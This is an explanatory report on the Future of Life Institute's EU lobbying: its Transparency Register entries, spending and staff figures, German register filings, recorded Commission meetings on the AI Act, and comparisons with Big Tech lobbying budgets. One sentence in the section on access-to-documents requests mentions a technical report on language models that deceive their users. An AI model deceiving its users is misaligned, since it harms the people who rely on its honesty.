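# The Future of Life Institute's EU lobbying disclosures and its meetings with the European Commission

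## What does the EU require lobbyists to disclose?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US non-profit organisation with an office in Brussels. It campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, makes research grants and runs educational projects. Its *About us* page, which dates from when the AI Act was still a proposal, lists two European priorities: the beneficial development of AI and the regulation of lethal autonomous weapons.

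The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. It bans a few uses, sets requirements for high-risk systems, and has separate rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can be used for many tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. FLI runs a website about the law and lobbies the EU institutions on AI policy. How much the public can learn about that lobbying depends on disclosure rules, which differ for non-profits and technology companies.

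### Who registers, and who checks the entries

The Transparency Register is the public database in which organisations that lobby the EU institutions describe themselves, their staff and their finances. The European Parliament and the European Commission set it up in 2011. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, joined under the European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021), which sets the current rules. The agreement defines lobbying broadly as any activity that aims to influence EU policy, legislation or decision-making. This includes meeting officials, answering consultations, publishing open letters and commissioning research. It excludes unplanned encounters and replies to an institution's specific request for facts or expertise.

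Registration is legally voluntary, but lobbyists who stay off the Register lose access. *Transparency in European Public Affairs* (Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel, 2025) describes the access each institution denies them. Commissioners, their cabinets (personal teams of political advisers) and Commission managers may meet only registered lobbyists. Lobbyists must also register to get a Parliament access pass or speak at its hearings. The rules apply whatever the lobbyist's size, legal form or home country, and an organisation with branches in several countries registers once for all of them.

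A separate draft law would cover lobbying on behalf of governments outside the EU. It is not part of the Register and is not yet in force. The member states agreed their negotiating position on it on 2 December 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Transparency of interest representation* (2026).

An entry names the person legally responsible for the organisation and the person in charge of its EU relations. It also covers the organisation's goals, the laws and policies it is trying to influence, the networks it belongs to, the number of people who lobby for it, and its finances. Registrants enter all of this themselves. The institutions' systems automatically add other fields, including meetings with senior Commission officials, seats on Commission expert groups, and the names of people with a Parliament accreditation, which lets registered lobbyists into the Parliament's buildings.

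Registrants must review their whole entry every 12 months. Under the EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines*, they should also update any information that changes within three months of the change. If an organisation misses the annual deadline, the system suspends its entry, then removes it 15 working days later if the organisation still hasn't updated it. The financial figures cover the last closed financial year, while the staff figure is current on the day of the update, so one entry can contain figures from different years.

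A joint Secretariat of staff from the three institutions runs the Register. Since the 2021 agreement, it has screened every new application before publication; earlier, an entry went online as soon as the lobbyist submitted it. The Secretariat also checks a selection of existing entries. Navarro and colleagues report 4,441 of these checks in 2024, equal to about a third of the nearly 13,000 organisations that *New data, more corporate access* (Kergueno, 2025) counted on the Register the following spring. In 2025, the Secretariat had made just over 1,800 checks of existing entries and more than 6,000 of new applications by mid-November.

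Despite these checks, the European Court of Auditors found duplicate entries, inconsistent financial data and blank mandatory fields in the register when it examined the years 2019 to 2022, though it noted that the Secretariat's work had recently improved. The Secretariat cannot fine anyone, because the agreement is not legislation, but it can remove an entry and, in serious cases, bar the lobbyist from registering again for up to two years. The auditors counted about 990 removals a year, nearly all after a quality check or a missed update. Only six in the four years followed a complaint and an investigation.

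### Two ways of reporting money

Until 2021, every registrant, commercial or not, had to estimate its annual spending on lobbying the EU. The 2021 agreement ended that requirement, and the new entry format took effect on 20 September that year. Since then, the type of financial information an organisation reports has depended on whose interests it represents.

| Interests represented | Typical registrants | Money figures in the entry |
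|---|---|---|
| Its own, or its members' | Companies, trade associations, trade unions | Annual cost of EU lobbying, as a band; cost of each hired consultancy or law firm, as a band |
| Its clients' | Lobbying consultancies, law firms | Revenue from each client for EU lobbying, as a band |
| Non-commercial | NGOs, foundations, think tanks, universities | Total budget, as an exact sum; types of funding; names and amounts of the largest contributors |

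All registrants must also declare any EU grants that help to pay their operating costs.

The agreement sets 33 bands for the annual cost of lobbying. The lowest is "under €10,000". Bands are €100,000 wide between €100,000 and €1 million, €250,000 wide from there to €3 million, and then €500,000 and finally €1 million wide. The top band starts at €10 million and has no upper limit, so a company that spent €30 million would report the same band as one that spent €10 million.

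A company estimates its lobbying costs by adding up the pay of its lobbying staff, a share of its office costs, and its spending on campaigns, events, consultants and trade association fees, counting only the part of each that concerns EU lobbying. The EU Transparency Register guidelines give the example of an organisation with 25 employees and €100,000 of office costs, or €4,000 per employee. If five full-time posts go to lobbying, the organisation counts €20,000 of office costs. The guidelines expressly allow a fee paid to a consultancy to appear both as a cost in the company's entry and as revenue in the consultancy's, so adding up the entries for a whole industry can count the same money twice.

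A non-commercial organisation does not have to declare a lobbying budget. It reports its total budget instead, which under the guidelines means "not only funds set aside for interest representation activities". If a non-profit has a budget of €20 million and spends €200,000 of it on lobbying the EU, its entry shows €20 million, while a company that spends the same amount on lobbying shows the band from €200,000 to €299,999. Reading the €20 million as a lobbying budget would overstate the non-profit's lobbying spending a hundredfold.

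In exchange, non-commercial organisations disclose who funds them, which companies do not. They must name every contributor who gave more than €10,000 and more than 10% of the total budget. Because both conditions have to hold, a non-profit with a budget of €20 million would not have to name a donor who gave €1.9 million.

Registrants choose which interests they represent, and that choice determines which figures they must disclose. They also pick a label such as "NGO" or "think tank", which is used only for statistics. The European Court of Auditors found 3,529 registrants under the label for NGOs, platforms and networks. Of these, 1,207 had declared that they promoted their own or their members' interests, and so disclosed no funders. Some may well have chosen correctly, since a non-profit association of companies represents commercial interests. But the auditors were concerned to find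 no evidence of systematic checks on NGOs that had registered before the 2021 agreement. FLI joined the Register in June 2021, about three months before the new format, so its record begins under the old rules.

### How staff time becomes full-time equivalents

Commercial and non-commercial registrants report their lobbying staff in the same way, which makes staff a better basis for comparison than money. For each person who lobbies the EU, the registrant selects one of five shares of a full-time job: 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. The Register adds these up into full-time equivalents (FTE). In the guidelines' example, three employees who lobby for 40, 20 and 10 hours of a 40-hour week count as 100%, 50% and 25%, which makes 1.75 FTE.

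Someone who spends 35% of their time on lobbying must be recorded as 25% or 50%, and in a team of three or four people this rounding can noticeably change the total. The count includes employees, unpaid volunteers, interns and outside consultants, and it must include everyone with a Parliament accreditation. It should leave out staff who only do research or manage projects. Under the guidelines, registrants make a good-faith estimate of where research ends and lobbying begins.

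### Which meetings the Commission publishes

The Commission has published lobby meetings since December 2014. For the first ten years, only Commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general, who head the Commission's departments, had to disclose their meetings. The Good Lobby, a non-profit that works on lobbying transparency, puts that group at around 400 people.

On 4 December 2024 the Commission replaced the old rules with two decisions, which apply from 1 January 2025. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* keeps the duty of Commissioners and their cabinets to publish information about meetings with lobbyists. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* extends it to all staff with management functions, down to heads of unit. Within two weeks of a meeting, the Commission must publish the date, place, subject, official's name and organisations present. It must also publish minutes with the main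 points and positions, but the record does not name individual lobbyists.

Kergueno estimates that the extension brought in about 1,100 more officials. Kergueno counted 5,813 published meetings between the start of the new Commission in December 2024 and early April 2025, compared with 2,183 over a similar period of the previous Commission. An organisation may therefore have more published meetings after January 2025 without lobbying more than before.

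The rule still does not cover most Commission staff. A policy officer below head of unit in DG CNECT, the department that drafted the AI Act and houses the AI Office, can meet a lobbyist without publishing anything. The lobbyist does not have to be on the Register, although the Commission strongly recommends that staff check. Chance encounters are exempt at every level. So are meetings at which an organisation supplies facts or expertise that the Commission has specifically requested, which could matter for a body with technical knowledge. The European Court of Auditors pointed out that emails and unscheduled phone calls do not count as meetings.

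Disclosure rules are also weak for targeted consultations, to which the Commission invites selected participants. The Commission is revising its consultation rules, but Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) object in *By invitation only* that the revision sets no registration or transparency requirements for these consultations.

Members of the European Parliament and their assistants have had to publish their scheduled lobby meetings since November 2023, but they may still meet unregistered lobbyists. *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* (Porche, 2025) reported more than 30,000 published meetings in the first year after the 2024 election, and 88 members who had declared none. About half of the declarations gave the organisation's name as free text instead of linking to its Register entry, so a search for one organisation can miss some of its meetings.

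The Council discloses the least. Only its secretary-general and directors-general are barred from meeting unregistered lobbyists, and at the time of the audit even they did not have to publish their meetings. The member states have promised to publish the lobby meetings of their ambassadors and deputy ambassadors to the EU, but only during their country's turn in the Council's rotating presidency and the six months before it.

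### What LobbyFacts and Integrity Watch add

The website LobbyFacts makes these data easier to use. It is a joint project of Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence on politics. It copies the Register every day, has archived the entries since 2012, and links each registrant to its meetings with the Commission. The Register's own website shows the current entry, and the EU's data portal has earlier declarations, but LobbyFacts lets a reader follow one organisation's entry through successive versions.

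LobbyFacts shows no data between 20 September 2021 and 13 May 2022. Its *Disclaimer* explains that the official files lacked some financial data while registrants were moving to the new format. Since the change, LobbyFacts has also left non-commercial organisations out of its rankings by lobbying expenditure. The two groups that run the site want the EU to require a lobbying figure from every registrant again, so that different types of organisation can be compared.

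LobbyFacts calls the Commission meetings it counts "high-level". Since January 2025, these have also included meetings with managers such as heads of unit, so a total that spans that date mixes two definitions. The site also reproduces errors in the official data, which omits some meetings and lists others twice, perhaps because a Commissioner and a cabinet member both attended.

Integrity Watch EU belongs to the Brussels office of Transparency International, the anti-corruption organisation. It covers meetings with members of the Parliament as well as with the Commission, and updates daily. Kergueno explains that if three organisations attend one meeting, the site records a meeting for each of them. Its counts are therefore useful for measuring how often a given organisation gained access, but adding them up across all organisations gives a higher total than the number of meetings officials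 held.

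## What has the Future of Life Institute declared about its spending and staff?

FLI joined the Transparency Register on 24 June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Its registration number is 787064543128-10. The known versions of its entry contain two figures for EU lobbying costs, one for 2020 and one for 2024. The rules required FLI to report the 2020 figure. The 2024 figure was voluntary, because FLI declares itself a non-commercial organisation and no longer has to report a lobbying budget.

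### The entry year by year

The 2024 row below comes from an archived copy of the entry dated 8 May 2025, so its staff numbers are from May 2025. The last column comes from the entry of FLI's consultancy, Dentons Global Advisors. Figures in blank cells are unknown.

| Financial year | Cost in FLI's entry | People | FTE | Live Parliament accreditations | Consultancy's revenue from FLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
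| 2020 | €17,500 (apparently the midpoint of a band) | | | | |
| 2021 | | | | | |
| 2022 | | | | | |
| 2023 | | | | | €100,000–199,999, for the AI Act |
| 2024 | No formal cost; €446,619 in a voluntary statement | 6 | 3.25 | 0 | |
| 2025 | | | | | |

FLI's entry also covers its funding and the networks it belongs to. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile by the conservative Capital Research Center in the US, cites the May 2024 version of the entry and gives FLI's 2023 income as $624,714, of which one individual donated $600,000. FLI covered the rest of its spending from cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, donated in 2021. FLI had put most of that gift into an endowment.

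The networks were a safety consortium run by the US standards institute NIST, a forum on AI cooperation hosted by the think tanks Brookings and CEPS, and the Partnership on AI.

### What the €446,619 covers

In a free-text field for complementary information, FLI described this figure as its "annual spend on EU advocacy", including staff salaries and spending on Dentons Global Advisors. The financial year ran from January to December 2024. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute* (2026), a page that checks a claim about FLI against its source, quotes the sentence. An AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, made the check on 31 March 2026, but the figure does not depend on the model's judgement because the page reproduces FLI's own words.

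FLI's statement is more precise than a company's declaration would be, since a company with the same costs would report only the band from €400,000 to €499,999. But FLI says only that the total "includes" salaries and the consultancy, without saying whether it also covers anything else, such as the office costs and association fees that a company would have to count.

The consultancy's own entry gives a rough idea of how much of the money it received. LobbyFacts' *DGA Group Europe SA* (2025) shows the entry of 21 January 2025, by which time Dentons Global Advisors Europe had changed its name to DGA Group Europe. The entry lists 64 clients for 2023, including FLI, which paid between €100,000 and €199,999. The AI Act is the only subject listed for FLI. Eight clients were in higher fee bands. The firm also worked on the AI Act for Pinterest and for ISACA, an association of IT professionals.

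FLI appears again in the firm's list of current clients, which gives no amounts. If FLI's fee in 2024 was in the same band as in 2023, it made up between 22% and 45% of the €446,619, leaving about €247,000 to €347,000 for salaries and any other costs. FLI's total already includes the fee, so adding the two figures would count it twice.

### How many people lobby for FLI

The archived copy from May 2025 lists six people: three who spend 75% of their time on EU lobbying, one who spends 50% and two who spend 25%. Together they make up 3.25 full-time equivalents.

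The 3.25 FTE total is approximate because the Register offers only fixed percentages for each person's time. If FLI rounded each person's time to the nearest option, the true total could be anywhere from about 2.6 to 4.0 FTE. Dividing the €446,619 in spending by 3.25 would not give a reliable cost per FTE, because the spending is from 2024 and includes a consultancy's fee, while the staff figure is from May 2025.

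The claim that Longterm Wiki was checking gave different numbers, with five people, 2.5 FTE and three Parliament accreditations. Its staff figures are lower by exactly one person working at 75%, so a single arrival or departure would explain the difference. Because the claim is undated, it is impossible to tell which version of the entry it reflects, or whether the team grew or shrank.

The accreditation counts may differ for a similar reason. The copy that Longterm Wiki checked had no live accreditations, and the page suggests that the two counts date from different times. Accreditations expire, and most of those in DGA Group Europe's entry ran for a year or two at most, so an organisation can go from three to none without losing any staff. A count of zero also doesn't mean that FLI had stopped lobbying the Parliament, since lobbyists can meet members elsewhere or online.

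### Why €17,500 and €446,619 do not make a growth rate

FLI's 2024 spending figure is between 18 and 45 times its 2020 spending, depending on where the real 2020 cost lay in the band from €10,000 to €24,999. The 2020 figure of €17,500, which implies more than 25-fold growth, is the midpoint of that band, and FLI probably never declared it.

LobbyFacts does not convert every band in the same way. The €5,575,000 it shows for DGA Group Europe is the sum of the lowest amounts in the bands for its 64 clients. A single figure on the site can therefore look more exact than the declaration it is based on.

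Even if both FLI figures were exact, they might not cover the same kinds of cost. The first was an estimate under the Register's old rules, while FLI chose what to include in the second.

In 2020 FLI spent a total of $468,809 worldwide, according to the US tax filings that InfluenceWatch cites, and in 2021 it spent about $16.1 million. FLI's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) describes a small, largely volunteer-run organisation that began turning into an international NGO in 2021, then restructured and hired more staff in 2022. The EU had not yet proposed the AI Act in 2020, and it adopted the law and began preparing to apply it in 2024. Comparing 2020 with 2024 therefore combines the growth of the whole organisation with the arrival of a law central to its work.

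The entry shows that FLI spent far more on EU lobbying in 2024 than in 2020, when its declared spending fell in a band below €25,000. It gives no figures for 2021, 2022 or 2023, so it does not show whether spending rose steadily or jumped in one year.

### The grant to The Future Society

FLI also funds other organisations that lobby the EU, including The Future Society, a US non-profit that works on AI governance. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) lists a contribution of €365,000 from FLI in 2023, which was 18% of The Future Society's budget of €1,990,992. It was the third-largest contribution, after €750,000 from DALHAP Investments and €377,000 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

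The Future Society was trying to influence some of the same laws as FLI, including the AI Act, and declared four people who lobbied part-time, or 2 FTE in total. But it did not state in its entry what FLI's grant was for, and its budget pays for all its work, including research and an annual conference. It also declared that it represents only its own interests. The entry therefore gives no basis for treating the €365,000, or any particular share of it, as lobbying money.

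The grant is separate from the €446,619, which covers a different year and which FLI describes as spending on its own salaries and consultancy. Other FLI grants to registered groups may not appear in the Register by name. Under the 10% threshold for naming donors, a group the size of The Future Society could receive about €199,000 from FLI without naming it. InfluenceWatch says FLI's past grants ranged from $22,000 to $1,401,000, so some were well below that level.

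### What FLI declares in Germany

Germany has its own register for organisations that lobby the Bundestag (its parliament) or the federal government. FLI has been in it since 31 January 2022. Germany votes on EU laws in the Council, so lobbying in Berlin can also concern the AI Act, and FLI's German entries describe what it wanted from that law.

| Financial year | Declared spending in Germany | Lobbying staff |
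|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €20,001–30,000 | 1 to 10 people |
| 2023 | | |
| 2024 | €40,001–50,000 | 0.08 FTE |
| 2025 | €0 | 0.00 FTE |

The 2022 figures come from Lobbyregister's *Future of Life Institute* (2023), which lists two EU proposals as FLI's targets: the AI Act and the AI Liability Directive, a draft law on compensation for harm caused by AI. FLI declined to provide its 2022 accounts because the audit was not finished, and referred readers to its website and EU entry instead.

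A year later FLI declared a more specific aim. Lobbyregister's *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), a June 2024 entry on the AI Act, lists it as the regulation of general-purpose AI models. By June 2025 FLI had turned to the Code of Practice, which sets out how providers of such models can comply with the law. In Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025), FLI asks for the code to require testing by qualified, independent third parties.

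The 12 February 2026 version of Lobbyregister's *Future of Life Institute* (2026) lists spending of more than €40,000 for 2024 and 0.08 FTE, or about four weeks of one person's time in a year. Salaries alone are unlikely to explain that much spending for so little work, and the entry states that FLI also hires others to lobby for it.

These sums should not be added to the €446,619. The German register covers a different set of officials, and FLI's EU statement does not specify whether it includes work on EU laws in national capitals. Someone who lobbied officials in both Brussels and Berlin on the AI Act could be counted in both figures.

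According to the German entry, FLI received about €20.3 million in donations in 2024, more than 99% of which came from the Lightcone Foundation as an unrestricted gift. FLI's declared EU spending that year equaled about 2.2% of those donations.

The 30 June 2026 version of Lobbyregister's *Future of Life Institute* (2026) shows about €38.5 million in donations for 2025, again nearly all from the Lightcone Foundation. It shows no spending on lobbying in Germany and no staff time. EU legislation remains among FLI's general interests, but the only specific project is a treaty on autonomous weapons. FLI wants Germany to start negotiations to ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control and to limit other autonomous weapons.

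The zero is hard to reconcile with an entry by FTI Consulting. Lobbyregister's *Einführung eines Abkommens über Autonomie in Waffensystemen* (2025) shows that FLI had hired the firm to work on the same treaty. FTI registered the project in August 2025 and was to follow the German debate and arrange meetings and events with members of the Bundestag, ministry staff, NGOs and think tanks. FLI may have paid in another year or left the fee out of its declaration, but neither entry explains the difference.

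## Which Commission officials has the institute met?

An archived LobbyFacts page retrieved in April 2026 gives a total of seven high-level Commission meetings for FLI. It is not known which Commissioners, cabinets or departments FLI met, what they discussed, or when they met, including at what stage of the AI Act. FLI's live entries in the Transparency Register and on LobbyFacts should list the meetings.

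### What the seven could include

The seven may include managers as well as Commissioners and cabinet members, because LobbyFacts widened its count in 2025. The total includes nothing after April 2026 and may stop earlier, because the archived page could be an old version of the entry.

A meeting's date and who attended for the Commission determine whether it could appear in the count. The table shows how the publication rules apply to the three stages of the AI Act.

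| Stage | Commissioners, cabinets and directors-general | Other managers in DG CNECT, including its AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, 2021 to 2023 | Published | Not published |
| Code of Practice, 2024 to 2025 | Published | Published from January 2025 |
| Amendments, from November 2025 | Published | Published |

If any of the seven meetings took place after 1 January 2025, the Commission should have published minutes as well. For earlier meetings, anyone who wants minutes usually has to request them.

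### The Future Society's count

In September 2024, LobbyFacts also listed seven meetings for The Future Society, the AI governance group that FLI helps to fund, but in its case the details are known.

| Date | Official | Cabinet | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2022 (listed twice) | Dimitri Lorenzani | Maroš Šefčovič | Strategic foresight |
| 6 October 2023 | Werner Stengg | Věra Jourová | AI Act |
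| 23 November 2023 | Maurits-Jan Prinz | Thierry Breton | AI Act |
| 30 November 2023 | Werner Stengg | Věra Jourová | AI Act |
| 11 March 2024 | Werner Stengg | Margrethe Vestager | Implementation of the AI Act and set-up of the AI Office |
| 27 June 2024 | Werner Stengg | Margrethe Vestager | Governance and implementation of the AI Act |

The Future Society therefore had six meetings, not seven. All were with cabinet members rather than Commissioners, and five were online. The two entries for August 2022 differ only in the portfolio given for Šefčovič. LobbyFacts suspects that the site records a meeting as a new one when the Commission edits it after publication. FLI's total could contain a similar duplicate.

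The Future Society's count also covers a shorter period than FLI's and includes only the most senior officials. So by September 2024, FLI had no more recorded meetings than The Future Society, although FLI later declared a larger lobbying team. The Future Society joined the Register in 2018, three years before FLI, but those extra years added no meetings to its count, because its earliest listed meeting was in August 2022.

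### Commissioners and their cabinets

FLI lobbied on the AI Act from the start of the negotiations. According to NEWS.am, which summarised a Politico article from late 2022, FLI opened its Brussels office in mid-2021 and had a team of three there. Mark Brakel, a former diplomat, was its director of European policy. FLI wanted the ban on manipulative AI to cover more than the "subliminal" methods in the Commission's proposal.

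The officials in that account worked in the Parliament. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the centre-right member Axel Voss, called FLI pragmatic and praised its legal and technical expertise. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's two lead members on the law, was pushing for a more comprehensive ban. The Commission had already made its proposal, and the Parliament and the Council were amending it, so lobbyists had good reason to focus on those two institutions. LobbyFacts' count would not include that lobbying.

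Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counts 97 meetings that senior Commission officials held on AI in 2023, of which 12 were with civil society, one with academics or research institutes, and the rest with industry. The study came out in November, so it can't cover the whole year. If FLI met a Commissioner or cabinet member about AI in the months it covers, that meeting should be one of the 12.

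Access-to-documents requests are another possible source of names. EU law lets people request documents from the institutions, which have 15 working days to reply and can extend the deadline by another 15. AsktheEU.org publishes requests and the replies.

In *Meetings on the AI Act*, a July 2023 request filed on behalf of Corporate Europe Observatory, Vranken (2023) asked the services of Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, for papers on six meetings held between March and May that year. The meetings were with OpenAI, Twilio, Google, Spotify, Snap and, jointly, Universal Music and the record industry body IFPI. Vranken didn't ask about FLI, and the titles of the released files don't mention it, so the request doesn't show whether FLI met Vestager or her cabinet.

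The same is true of *Meetings* (Hancock and Volpicelli, 2024), a request that two Politico journalists made in May 2024. It covered Vestager's and the cabinet's meetings with a list of organisations between January and April 2024. The list included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, but not FLI. The Commission released Apollo's emails requesting the meeting, the minutes of 19 April 2024, follow-up correspondence, and a technical report on language models that deceive their users.

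That release contains minutes of at least seven meetings, so Vestager's team seems to have kept minutes routinely. If FLI met the cabinet in the same period, minutes probably exist, and a request naming FLI could obtain them.

FLI's use of a consultancy makes its meetings harder to find. Dentons Global Advisors worked for FLI on the AI Act in 2023 and could have met officials without FLI staff present. In the Politico request, one meeting is listed under both Milltown Partners, a consultancy, and Onfido, an identity-verification company. If an official recorded only the consultancy, a search for its client would miss the meeting.

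### DG CNECT during the negotiations

Most officials who worked on the text of the AI Act did not have to publish their meetings at the time, so a request to their department was one of the few ways to find out whom they met. Vranken (2023) asked DG CNECT for this information on 25 May 2023, in a broader request also titled *Meetings on the AI Act*.

The request covered all meetings and correspondence on the AI Act between three of the department's units and outside stakeholders since the start of that year, including emails and notes of phone calls. It would have covered FLI and any consultancy acting for it.

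DG CNECT asked Vranken to narrow the request, extended its deadline to 7 July and then missed it. After two reminders, Vranken filed a formal appeal in late September, and the Commission also missed its extended deadline for answering the appeal. It eventually replied with 16 attachments. It is unknown whether FLI appears in any of them.

AsktheEU.org's *Bram Vranken* (2026), a list of about 72 requests, dates the last response in the case to 13 November 2023, almost six months after the request. The list includes two more requests that could have produced documents mentioning FLI. One was for documents on the Vestager cabinet's AI Act meetings in June and July 2023, when lobby meetings with the Commission on AI peaked, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The other concerned Justice Commissioner Didier Reynders's cabinet. The Commission answered both in October 2023, but it is not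 known whether the replies mention FLI.

### What FLI was asking for in March 2024

The Future of Life Institute's *EU Commission Manifesto* (13 March 2024) calls the AI Act a "done deal" and makes seven recommendations to the next Commission for putting it into practice.

Two concern the resources of the AI Office, which was to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI. FLI wanted the office to offer salaries that could compete with industry, appoint leaders who understood the technology and its risks, and bring in temporary staff from companies and civil society. It said the UK's AI Safety Institute already used such temporary staff. FLI also thought the office's budget was too small. Reports at the time suggested it would get €12.76 million in 2025, about half the €24.33 million that the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU watchdog with 89 staff, had for 2024. FLI asked for guaranteed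 funding in the short term and a dedicated line in the EU's 2028–2034 budget.

FLI also wanted civil society groups to help draft the Codes of Practice. The AI Act said only that they "may support the process", and FLI feared that industry would use the codes to reduce its own duties. Its other requests on the AI Act were for:

- short, usable guidance, including on how companies should report serious incidents
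- pressure on member states to appoint and properly fund their national authorities, with appointments made within 12 months
- a leading role for the AI Office in international cooperation, including with the AI safety institutes in the US, the UK and Japan.

The remaining recommendation was to resume work on the AI Liability Directive. FLI proposed strict liability for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, so a victim would not have to prove the provider was at fault. Other AI systems would fall under fault-based liability.

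Six of the seven recommendations involve the AI Office. The Future Society discussed the office's set-up with Werner Stengg two days before the date on the manifesto, so cabinet members were hearing from non-profits about it. FLI may also have raised its own requests in meetings, but there is no evidence of when or with whom.

### The AI Office and the Code of Practice

Euronews' *AI Act* reported that the Commission announced the structure of the AI Office on 29 May 2024, with Lucilla Sioli in charge. Sioli ranked below DG CNECT's director-general, so any meeting she had with FLI during the rest of 2024 did not have to appear in the published data. That period included the first months of work on the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

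From September 2024, 13 experts appointed by the Commission drafted the code. Some 1,000 participants could comment in plenary sessions and workshops, according to Euronews (2025). The European Commission says the AI Office coordinated the discussions, documented their results and made sure that participants could contribute. An organisation could therefore make its case in this process without requesting a separate meeting, and taking part would not normally add to the number of meetings LobbyFacts lists for it.

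FLI's entry in the German Lobbyregister includes its request that the code require independent testing, but does not identify anyone in the Commission as the recipient.

Trindade Pereira (2025) reported in *Who has the Commission had meetings with* that NGOs accounted for 16% of the Commission's meetings from December 2024 to 7 April 2025, during part of the drafting. Based on Kergueno's count of all meetings in that period, this would be about 930 NGO meetings, on all subjects. Even if all seven of FLI's meetings had taken place in those four months, they would have made up less than 1% of the NGO total.

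### The amendments to the AI Act

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify parts of the AI Act in a package called the digital omnibus. The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, according to Lexgo's *AI Act reloaded?* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Timeline* dates the final approval to 29 June. The changes postpone the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 where the AI is built into a product.

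The published record should be most complete for this stage, because the rules on managers' meetings and minutes applied throughout. But the count of seven was made no later than April 2026, so it doesn't cover the final weeks of negotiation. It also can't show whether FLI met anyone about the amendments before then.

Vranken also asked DG CNECT about its "reality checks" for the digital omnibus, sessions where the Commission hears how existing rules work in practice. AsktheEU.org lists the request as successful, and Vranken's last message there is from November 2025. The released documents might show which organisations took part, but it is unknown whether FLI did.

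## How do its figures compare with those of large technology companies?

FLI declared that it spent €446,619 on EU lobbying in 2024. Meta, which has the largest declared lobbying budget of any technology company, reports spending at least €10 million a year, more than 22 times as much.

The totals for the whole industry come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, the two campaign groups behind LobbyFacts. Both groups want the EU to protect its decisions on digital rights from technology companies, much as it has promised to do with tobacco companies. Their data come from the companies' own Register entries, so readers can check the figures themselves.

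### Two studies with different totals

Every two years since 2021, the groups have added up what the digital industry declares it spends on EU lobbying. The totals were €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in October 2025, according to *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (Stieffatre, 2025).

The latest total covers 733 registrants (TechCentral.ie, 2025), and the 2023 total covered 651 companies and trade associations (Corporate Europe Observatory, *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow*, 2023). The average budget therefore rose from about €174,000 to €206,000. Some of the increase came from new arrivals in Brussels, such as the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI, and some from established lobbyists spending more.

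Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* puts lobbying spending at €10 million for Meta and €7 million each for Microsoft and Apple. The ten largest spenders, including the trade association DigitalEurope, account for €49 million, almost a third of the total.

The industry's lobbying staff grew from 699 full-time equivalents in 2023 to 890, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*. DigitalEurope's director-general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, told the newspaper that the association had grown because manufacturing, healthcare and other industries were becoming digital.

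*Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, a translated German news article, reports that companies declare their costs in bands, so the groups used the lowest value of each band, or €5,000 for the bottom one. The total is therefore a cautious estimate.

In June 2026 the groups published a study of all industries, LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). It gives €73 million for the technology sector, counting only the 23 technology companies and associations that declare at least €1 million a year. The total is lower because of this threshold, not because the industry halved its spending. Meta was again first with €10 million or more, followed by Amazon with €9 million, Apple with €8 million and Microsoft with €7 million.

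### How FLI's money and staff compare

The table uses the June 2026 figures for the individual companies.

| Compared with | Declared spending | FLI's €446,619 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | €10 million or more | 4.5% at most |
| Amazon | €9 million | 5.0% |
| Apple | €8 million | 5.6% |
| Microsoft | €7 million | 6.4% |
| 23 largest technology registrants (2026) | €73 million | 0.6% |
| 733 digital-industry registrants (2025) | €151 million | 0.3% |

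Two news reports of the same *Financial Times* analysis give different figures for Google's spending. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) gives €4.5 million, while *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) gives €5.5 million to €6 million. The lower figure may come from an older declaration, since Google raised its declared budget by €1 million within the past year, according to LobbyControl. FLI spends between 7% and 10% as much as Google, depending on which figure is right.

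The industry's 890 FTE staff are about 270 times FLI's 3.25, but they are spread across 733 organisations. The average is about 1.2 FTE and €206,000 per organisation, and FLI declares more than twice as much of both. FLI is a small lobbyist next to Meta but a fairly large one next to the typical technology company or association on the Register, especially as the ten biggest spenders pull the average up.

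### How far to trust the ratios

FLI's spending figure is for 2024, and its staff figure dates from May 2025. The October 2025 study is the closest match, because most companies' entries would then have covered 2024. The 2026 study generally reflects a later year, for which FLI's spending is unknown.

Meta is in the top spending band, which has no upper limit, so FLI spent at most 4.5% of what Meta did. If Meta spent €15 million, for example, the share would be 3%. FLI reported an exact sum, while the groups counted each company at the bottom of its band. Counted the same way, FLI's spending would be €400,000, or 4% of Meta's minimum.

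The digital industry lobbies on consumer law, telecommunications, data protection and competition as well as AI. FLI's declared EU work is much narrower, and the AI Act was the only subject its consultancy listed for FLI in 2023. The Register does not show how much an organisation spends on each law, so it can't be used to compare FLI's spending on AI with Meta's.

Industry totals can also count membership fees twice, once for a company such as Amazon and again for an association it belongs to, such as DigitalEurope. The 2026 study leaves out consultancies and law firms to avoid double counting, but it includes both companies and their associations.

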